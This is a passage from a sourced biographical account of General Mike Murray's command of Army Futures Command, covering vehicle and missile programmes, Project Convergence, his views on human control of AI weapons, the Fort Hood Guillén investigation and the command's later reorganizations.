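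The Army agreed with this recommendation in 2019 but largely kept its rule. In November 2024 it told GAO that soldiers were trying prototypes in the field but that it would continue to work to the lower standard. After a meeting with Army officials in April 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation online as only partly addressed. GAO had closed its other three recommendations, which concerned lessons from the teams and the management of the reorganization.

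### The Bradley replacement

The search for a new infantry fighting vehicle tested all of these ideas. The Bradley had been in service since 1981. It holds seven infantry soldiers, two fewer than a full squad, and years of upgrades had used up its spare weight capacity and electrical power. In Iraq, crews had to switch off some electronics to run the jammers that protected them from roadside bombs. The Army had already tried and failed twice to replace the Bradley, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (OMFV) Program* (2021) recounts.

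The third attempt began in June 2018. In its preliminary requirements, the Army wanted a vehicle that soldiers could also drive by remote control, with a crew of no more than two and room for at least six infantry. It had to survive on a modern battlefield, and a C-17 transport aircraft had to be able to carry two at once. Those last two requirements conflicted, since protection usually means heavy armour. When the Army invited bids on 29 March 2019, it called the requirements "aggressive" and warned that companies might not be able to meet them all. The secretary of the Army had also shortened the schedule.

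The competition soon had only one bidder left, General Dynamics. BAE Systems, the Bradley's maker, decided not to bid, and the Army disqualified the vehicle offered by Raytheon and Rheinmetall. On 16 January 2020 Jette and Murray told reporters that the Army was cancelling the competition to rethink the requirements and timetable, Janes reported. Officials admitted that the combination had "overwhelmed industry's ability to respond".

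Murray had told Dilanian and Howard only months before that the command was, in many cases, "very much focused on schedule first". He had also predicted that something would go wrong and that the Army's reaction would matter most. The Army did fairly well by that standard, because it stopped before choosing a company to build prototypes. Its previous attempt, the Ground Combat Vehicle, had lasted four years and cost $1.5 billion. But that program had also failed because of impossible requirements, and the Army had since put engineers, testers and buyers on one team so that somebody would object to such requirements before companies had to. Either nobody objected forcefully enough or the Army put the schedule ahead of their objections.

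The Army reopened the competition on 7 February 2020 with a short list of desired features instead of detailed requirements, and took on most of the early cost. In July 2021 it chose five companies to produce design concepts: the three from the first round, plus Oshkosh Defense and Point Blank Enterprises. It planned to ask for detailed designs in May 2022, almost four years after the program began.

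GAO's *Next Generation Combat Vehicles* (2020) praised the cross-functional team for improving communication, but criticized the Army for postponing important engineering reviews and for giving Congress a single total cost estimate without a range to show its uncertainty. That estimate was $46 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *GAO Questions Army's $62B Cost Estimates For Combat Vehicles* (2020). The Army agreed to change both practices.

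### Project Convergence

New vehicles and missiles would take years, but Project Convergence let the Army test sooner whether it could connect its sensors to its weapons. The first experiment took place at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, in the autumn of 2020.

Satellites photographed the ground, and software searched the images for possible targets, then passed the details to artillery batteries and generated an order to fire. A person had to approve the order before it went to the guns. Soldiers also tried other equipment there, including a drone system that they loaded onto a Black Hawk helicopter.

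Murray gave several figures for the time saved. Breaking Defense reported that, before the exercise, he said earlier Army tests had cut the time between detecting a target and firing from tens of minutes to "less than 20 seconds". Afterwards he once spoke of "tens of seconds" and, according to Army Times' *Army commanders must navigate changing rules of war on future complex battlefields* (2021), said that processes that had taken ten minutes or more now took ten seconds. He may have been timing different parts of the sequence. All the figures suggest a large gain, but they are too imprecise to compare with another army's results or with a later exercise.

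Speed was also the easiest thing to measure. The timings do not measure how often the software missed targets or picked out harmless objects, or how well it would work against an enemy using jamming and decoys. Rob Lawless, a West Point professor, raised the case in 2021 of an armoured vehicle that gives off the electronic signature of a city bus. An army that runs its own experiment also chooses the targets and where to point the sensors. Murray himself described the project to Warrior Maven, a military news site, as an experiment and a "learning project".

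The 2021 exercise was meant to be harder. Murray planned to put a command post at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, to reproduce the long distances of a large war, according to the U.S. Army's *Longer distances, remote teamwork to drive Project Convergence 21* (2021). The six-week programme would also test whether the Army's tools worked with those of the other services.

### Murray on AI and human control

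Murray made his most detailed public remarks about AI weapons on 22 April 2021, when he opened an online conference on the law of future war. Army Futures Command held the conference with West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of armed conflict. He recalled that throughout his career commanders had made life-and-death decisions around a map board, with a military lawyer beside them who "always got a say". He said a faster war might not leave 30 seconds for that conversation.

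He then described a swarm of 100 drones flying at an Army unit and asked whether a person could choose which to shoot first and "make 100 individual engagement decisions". AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority* (2021) records that he also asked whether a human in the loop was even necessary when the target was a machine. In a fuller quotation in Asia Times, he said he believed there were "nuanced cases where humans just won't be able to keep up". He had been blunter about lethal swarms in an interview for The National Interest's *Drone Swarms Could Be Too Fast to Handle. Is AI the Answer?*, saying "There is no human who will be able to keep up with that."

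On the second question, he pointed to weapons the Army already used. Its C-RAM guns, which protected bases in Iraq and Afghanistan, fired at incoming rockets and mortar rounds in response to a radar signal, and crews could set Patriot air-defense missiles to engage automatically.

Murray was firmest about lethal attacks on people. For any such attack, he said, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process", according to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021). Asia Times wrote that the rules on human control might need to be relaxed, but Murray is not quoted as proposing that. He said that his position fitted existing policy, that lawmakers set the policy, and that "now is the time to have that debate".

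He also argued that software could improve soldiers' decisions. When he was in a mechanized unit, he said, tank gunners learned to recognize vehicles from flash cards, and the Army let a 19-year-old who got 80 percent right operate a tank's main gun. Algorithms on experimental vehicles could now get about 98.8 percent right. He added that the software only made a recommendation and the soldier still pulled the trigger.

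The comparison is weaker than it sounds because 80 percent was the passing score for gunners, which does not show how well the average gunner did, while 98.8 percent was the level the software could reach in trials. Murray did not say what images the software had been tested on or how many of its mistakes were friendly or civilian vehicles identified as enemy ones.

Defense Department policy was looser than Murray's line on human targets, though Breaking Defense described that line as official policy. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment in advance by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon and what it may attack, without anyone having to approve each shot. The directive expressly allowed supervised automatic systems to defend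 bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that they did not select people as targets. This exception covers much of what Murray said about swarms. The directive required senior officials to review most other autonomous weapons but did not ban them. If Murray meant that a person must approve every attack on a human being, he was asking for more than the directive required. The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the same standard of judgment.

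The European Parliament had recently gone further than either. It held that a human exercising "meaningful control and judgment" must always make the decision to select a target and take lethal action, respecting the principles of necessity and proportionality. Murray's rule for human targets comes close to this. The harder disagreement is over his exception for machines, which is safe only if the system can tell that nobody is aboard. Breaking Defense noted that Patriot batteries in automatic mode killed three American and British airmen by mistake in 2003.

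A person's approval might not have prevented this. Soldiers have to trust the software enough to use it, but not so much that they fall into automation bias, the habit of accepting every recommendation. An operator with ten seconds to decide may approve whatever appears on the screen if the machine has nearly always been right.

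## The Fort Hood investigation, retirement and the command after Murray, 2020 to 2026

On 1 September 2020, as the Army prepared for the first Project Convergence, General Michael Garrett appointed Murray to investigate how leaders at Fort Hood, Texas, had handled the disappearance and death of one of their soldiers, Specialist Vanessa Guillén. Garrett was head of Forces Command, the headquarters above Fort Hood.

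### The killing of Vanessa Guillén

Guillén was 20 years old and repaired weapons for the 3rd Cavalry Regiment. According to the U.S. Army's *Fort Hood AR 15-6 Investigation Executive Summary*, she left one arms room on the morning of 22 April 2020 to check the serial number of a machine gun in another. At 10:23 her supervisor received a text from her phone with the number, and nobody heard from her again. She had left her debit card, military identity card and keys in the first room. Specialist Aaron Robinson was in charge of the second room. Investigators believe he killed her there and later hid her body outside the base. On 30 June he slipped away from the soldiers watching him and shot himself when police confronted him.

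The case caused national outrage, and the Army ordered two inquiries. Ryan McCarthy, by then secretary of the Army, appointed five civilians to the Fort Hood Independent Review Committee, which studied the whole base. That December the committee described "a permissive environment for sexual assault and sexual harassment", as quoted in ASIS International's *Fort Hood Investigation Disciplines 14 High-Level Commanders*. Good Morning America reported that the committee recommended 70 changes. McCarthy accepted all its findings and relieved or suspended 14 leaders.

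Murray had the narrower job of establishing what Guillén's chain of command had known and done, as Task & Purpose explained when the Army released his report. The FBI and other law enforcement agencies investigated the crime itself.

### How Murray investigated

An AR 15-6 investigation is an administrative inquiry under Army regulations. The investigating officer decides what probably happened based on the evidence and recommends action, but cannot try or punish anyone. The Army published a redacted version of Murray's findings as a memorandum in his name, *Army Regulation (AR) 15-6 Investigation* (2021). The conclusions are Murray's, although a large team did much of the work.

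The team stayed away from Fort Hood until 16 September to avoid interfering with the civilian committee. Over the next seven weeks it interviewed 151 witnesses, took more than 188 hours of testimony, and reviewed 6,138 emails and nearly 12,000 pages of documents. In October Garrett widened the inquiry to cover Robinson's possible harassment of another woman. Murray delivered the report on 24 November.

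Besides commanding a brigade at Fort Hood, Murray had been chief of staff of III Corps and Fort Hood, according to the National Defense University's *Michael "Mike" Murray*. This must have helped him understand how its headquarters should have worked, but it also meant he was judging a headquarters he had helped run more than ten years earlier. Murray called the investigation independent, and he was outside Fort Hood's chain of command, but he was still an Army general examining other Army generals.

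### What he found

Murray found that a supervisor had harassed Guillén, which commanders at Fort Hood had denied for months. In the late summer of 2019, the supervisor made a remark in Spanish that she took as an invitation to a "threesome". On a field exercise, the supervisor also came upon her while she was washing in the woods. Two soldiers reported the remark to the unit's leaders that autumn, but the leaders did not investigate. They also knew that the supervisor mistreated other soldiers, but responded with a move to another unit instead of formal action.

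Murray concluded that this harassment was unrelated to the killing. He found no credible evidence that Robinson had harassed Guillén or knew her outside work. But Robinson had harassed a different woman between April and September 2019, and her commanders had not followed the Army's policy on complaints.

Murray judged the search for Guillén "immediate and well-coordinated". The regiment's leaders quickly suspected that she had not left by choice, and they sent out thousands of soldiers with dogs and helicopters. His judgment fits the hours after the alarm was raised better than the hours before it. On the afternoon of 22 April, a sergeant had reported Guillén present without seeing her, because the unit had never made clear how to check on soldiers under the pandemic rules.

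There were also lapses in the arms room. Nobody signed for the keys that Robinson used that day. The base had not inspected the room between March 2017 and March 2020, and when it did, the inspector passed it but noted problems with how the unit controlled its keys.

From 24 April to 30 June the regiment listed Guillén as absent without leave, the status for soldiers who leave voluntarily. Army rules required this after 24 hours unless a commander could prove that the absence was involuntary. Murray called the effect misleading and proposed that units record a soldier's status as "unknown" for 48 hours and then as "missing" unless there was evidence that the soldier had left voluntarily. This would bring the family official help sooner. The Army updated its guidance on missing soldiers in 2020, so it may have acted before reading his recommendation.

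Murray most strongly criticized the acting senior commander of Fort Hood, a major general, for misjudging how serious the case was. The general and his staff had avoided the press to protect the criminal investigation, and they had no media plan until 29 June. By then, Murray wrote, they had lost the family's trust. He also found that Army criminal investigators had not made clear to Robinson's unit that he was more than a routine witness, which helped Robinson escape. The Army left the escape out of the key findings in its executive summary.

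### Discipline and the family's response

Murray recommended action against several leaders, and Garrett decided what action to take. On 30 April 2021, the Army announced that Garrett had ordered the removal of five current or former leaders in the regiment, three of whom would also receive formal reprimands (U.S. Army, 2021). Eight others faced reprimands, and one of them would also lose a post. The Army had already removed Major General Scott Efflandt, a deputy commander of III Corps, and the regiment's two most senior leaders.

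The Texas Tribune's *Army report finds Fort Hood soldier Vanessa Guillén reported being sexually harassed* (2021) put the total number of people disciplined at 21. The 14 people disciplined in December and the 13 in April add up to 27, so the counts either overlap or leave some people out. None of the soldiers disciplined faced criminal charges, though a reprimand in a permanent file often ends a career, as iNFOnews' *Army disciplines 21 at Fort Hood in probe of soldier's death* reported.

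The Guillén family was not satisfied with the report. Their lawyer, Natalie Khawam, told The Texas Tribune that it had many inconsistencies and reflected "a lot of damage control". She also objected that the Army had withheld the harasser's name. Major General Gene LeBoeuf, who presented the findings to reporters, said the Army withheld it because the person was not high-ranking and was entitled to due process.

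This argument is hard to settle because the Army blacked out many leaders' posts as well as their names, so outsiders often cannot tell who knew about the harassment or how senior they were. Advocates for victims of military sexual assault complained more broadly that the armed forces investigate themselves, and even a thorough inquiry by Murray could not resolve that complaint. Khawam wanted Congress to create a confidential system for reporting harassment and to make sexual harassment a crime under military law.

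### Retirement and later work

Murray gave up command of Army Futures Command at a ceremony in the Austin area on 3 December 2021. He left active duty on 1 February 2022, after nearly 40 years. Both dates appear in *John "Mike" Murray*, an undated biography on the website of Virtualitics, a software company.

At the ceremony, Army Secretary Christine Wormuth said the service had been "enormously fortunate" to have Murray as the command's first leader, and General James McConville, the chief of staff, called him "absolutely the right leader at the right time", Thompson reported. Such praise is usual at generals' farewells, and neither official compared the command's results with its original targets.

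He then set up a consulting business, M4 & Associates. In June 2022 the National Defense University listed him as a director of Hypori and a member of advisory groups at Boeing Defense and Capewell. He was also an adviser to Dell Technologies, Intraloop and Vita Inclinata. Most of these companies sell to the military.

### The 2022 change in authority

The Army had no permanent successor ready. Murray's deputy, Lieutenant General James Richardson, served as acting commander for nearly a year, which led some to doubt the command's future, according to Military Times' *Inside the US Army's new modernization mega command* (2025).

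On 3 May 2022, Wormuth narrowed the command's role through *Army Directive 2022-07 (Army Modernization Roles and Responsibilities)*. She cancelled two earlier directives and removed the wording that had made the command the leader of Army modernization and given it the task of matching resources to priorities. The command kept its research laboratories and its responsibility for designing future forces and developing requirements. The civilian assistant secretary for acquisition would oversee research, development and buying.

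Wormuth's reasons were both legal and practical. Federal law gives civilians control of buying, and she wrote that the earlier directives had made it unclear who was in charge. She also argued that new equipment needs many organizations at different stages, "not the unitary direction of one Army command". In Congress in 2018, Madeleine Bordallo had raised much the same worry about civilian control. Breaking Defense's *New Army directive shakes up modernization enterprise* (2022) reported that for several years the command had seemed to have more power than the civilian office in some disputes over buying, but that the civilian office now clearly had more.

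Opponents thought Wormuth's directive had removed the command's purpose. Tom Spoehr, a retired lieutenant general at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, said in Defense News' *In new directive, US Army reins in Army Futures Command* (2022) that the Army had mostly returned to its pre-2018 arrangements. Representative Mike Waltz feared a loss of funding authority. Wormuth replied that her directive "in no way downgrades Army Futures Command", Inside Defense reported. Some in the Senate were unconvinced, and text in the Congressional Record (2022) for September would have restored the command's 2020 powers if the Army failed to send Congress a plan within 180 days.

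The narrowing had begun while Murray was still in charge. Wormuth's references include a 2019 directive on how modernization money should flow, which the Army had cancelled in April 2021. Just before he retired, Murray told Defense News that he disagreed with people who wanted to move parts of the acquisition office into his command. "I think that tension is good," he said of the two organizations' different points of view.

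### Rainey and the merger

General James Rainey, who had served under Murray in Iraq, took command in the autumn of 2022. He spent more time on the distant future, especially on how soldiers and robots would fight together. His best-known line was "We will never again trade blood for first contact". Murray had made a similar argument in 2017 for sending machines first into the most dangerous tasks. Rainey and General Randy George, who became chief of staff in 2023, also gave new equipment directly to working units to try out, bypassing much of the usual testing and buying process.

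On 30 April 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to close Futures Command by merging it with Training and Doctrine Command, from which much of it had come in 2018. The Army created the Transformation and Training Command on 1 October 2025 and held the closing ceremony for Futures Command in Austin the next day. General David Hodne took charge of the merged command, which is the largest in the Army and has its headquarters in Austin.

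Army leaders gave two main reasons for the merger. They wanted fewer headquarters and generals, and they wanted the people who plan future units to work under the same commander as those who recruit and train the soldiers for them. Hodne argued that tanks, aircraft and drones had never changed warfare without new tactics and organizations. *Transformation and Training Command activated* (Borgeson, 2025) reports that George said the merger would "reverse stagnation". Rainey supported the decision and said Hodne would have more authority than he himself had held.

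Members of Congress complained mostly that the Army had not shown its reasoning. In June 2025 twelve legislators from both parties signed a letter asking for the full analysis behind the merger and an estimate of the savings, which they called unclear (Virginia Delegation, 2025). They had a local interest, since Fort Eustis in Virginia stood to lose a four-star headquarters and perhaps 250 intelligence posts. But Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, made a similar complaint about the Army's wider reorganization, telling its leaders that "we need to see your homework" (Congressional Research Service, *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals*, 2026).

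The merger may also bring back a problem that Futures Command was meant to solve. Before 2018, the people writing requirements competed for attention with training, recruiting and officer education inside one large command. They may have to again, depending largely on whether Hodne and his successors protect their time and staff.

John Ferrari, a retired major general at the American Enterprise Institute, gave a more basic explanation for the command's short life. He told Breaking Defense (*Army sunsets Futures Command, activates Transformation, Training Command*, 2025) that its founders had expected it to receive authority over buying, which it never got, and that it was not delivering the expected results. If he is right, the command had this weakness from the start. Murray did not create it, because the law and his superiors set the limits of his post, but he defended the arrangement until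 he left command.

### From futures to autonomous systems

The old command's planning centre at Fort Eustis soon changed its name again, becoming Futures and Concepts Command, a three-star headquarters under Hodne with more than 25,000 people. It held its opening ceremony on 12 February 2026 (Borgeson, 2026, *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM*).

On 30 September Hegseth announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare to serve all the armed forces. The next day the acting secretary of the Army, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to set up its own such command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). On 13 October General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, announced that Futures and Concepts Command would fill that role and become Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

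LaNeve said the change "goes beyond drones" (Lawrence, 2026, *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*). He told the command to design corps-level units that would use autonomous artillery, boats, scout vehicles and mine-clearing equipment. The Army also expected the command to speed up the work of the laboratories and experimental units it had inherited. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds supply, engineering and training to the command's areas of work. LaNeve also tried to reassure companies that the Army was "not walking away from modernization", a line Sampson (2026) used in the headline of *LaNeve to industry*.

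Telle left buying with the civilian acquisition office and told it to put one office in charge of purchasing the most important autonomous systems. The division of labour that Wormuth had enforced in 2022 therefore survived both reorganizations. The headquarters is supposed to work out what the Army needs, but its new name refers to one kind of answer, which may make it harder for the headquarters to conclude that a problem calls for something else.

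### What became of the programmes

Shortly before Murray left, the Army forecast that soldiers would have 24 of its 35 priority programmes by fiscal 2023 (Thompson, 2021, *Army thanks inaugural Army Futures Command leaders for exceptional service*). That figure included prototypes as well as finished systems. Several of the best-known programmes have since had clear outcomes. Newsroom America's *Army Redesignates Futures Command as Autonomy Command at AUSA 2026* (2026) has the latest news on two of them, from the conference where LaNeve spoke.

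| Programme | Latest reported state | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile short-range air defense | Fielded; the Army planned to add a battalion by September 2025 | Congressional Research Service, May 2026 |
| Typhon mid-range missile launcher | Fielded; three more batteries in production in 2025 | Congressional Research Service, May 2026 |
| Precision Strike Missile | Continues; Lockheed Martin has arranged for a new supplier of rocket motors | Newsroom America, October 2026 |
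| Indirect Fire Protection Capability, a defense against drones and missiles | Continues; companies are still competing to supply an interceptor | Newsroom America, October 2026 |
| Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft | Continues in development | Congressional Research Service, May 2026 |
| Project Convergence | Continues year-round | Military Times, October 2025 |
| Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft | Cancelled | Military Times, October 2025 |
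| Extended-Range Cannon Artillery | Cancelled | Military Times, October 2025 |

Murray's command can most clearly claim credit for Project Convergence, which it created. It can also reasonably claim credit for mobile air defense, because one of its teams wrote the requirement. But Murray's target date for the first battalions was fiscal 2020, and the Army was still adding one in 2025, so the time saved may have been less than he expected.

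The other successes are harder to attribute. General Mark Milley, who had proposed the command as chief of staff, said in 2022 that over two years it had turned more programmes into reality than the Army had in the previous four. Military Times noted that some of those programmes were in development before the command existed. A separate Army office developed Typhon. Several commanders, acquisition chiefs and Congresses will have handled the missile and the assault aircraft by the time the Army has them in large numbers.

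Later leaders canceled the scout aircraft and the cannon after Murray had retired. His teams had shaped the requirements for both, so he shares responsibility for what the Army set out to build. An army can cancel a sound design because money runs short or the threat changes, so the cancellations don't by themselves confirm GAO's 2019 warning about unproven technology.
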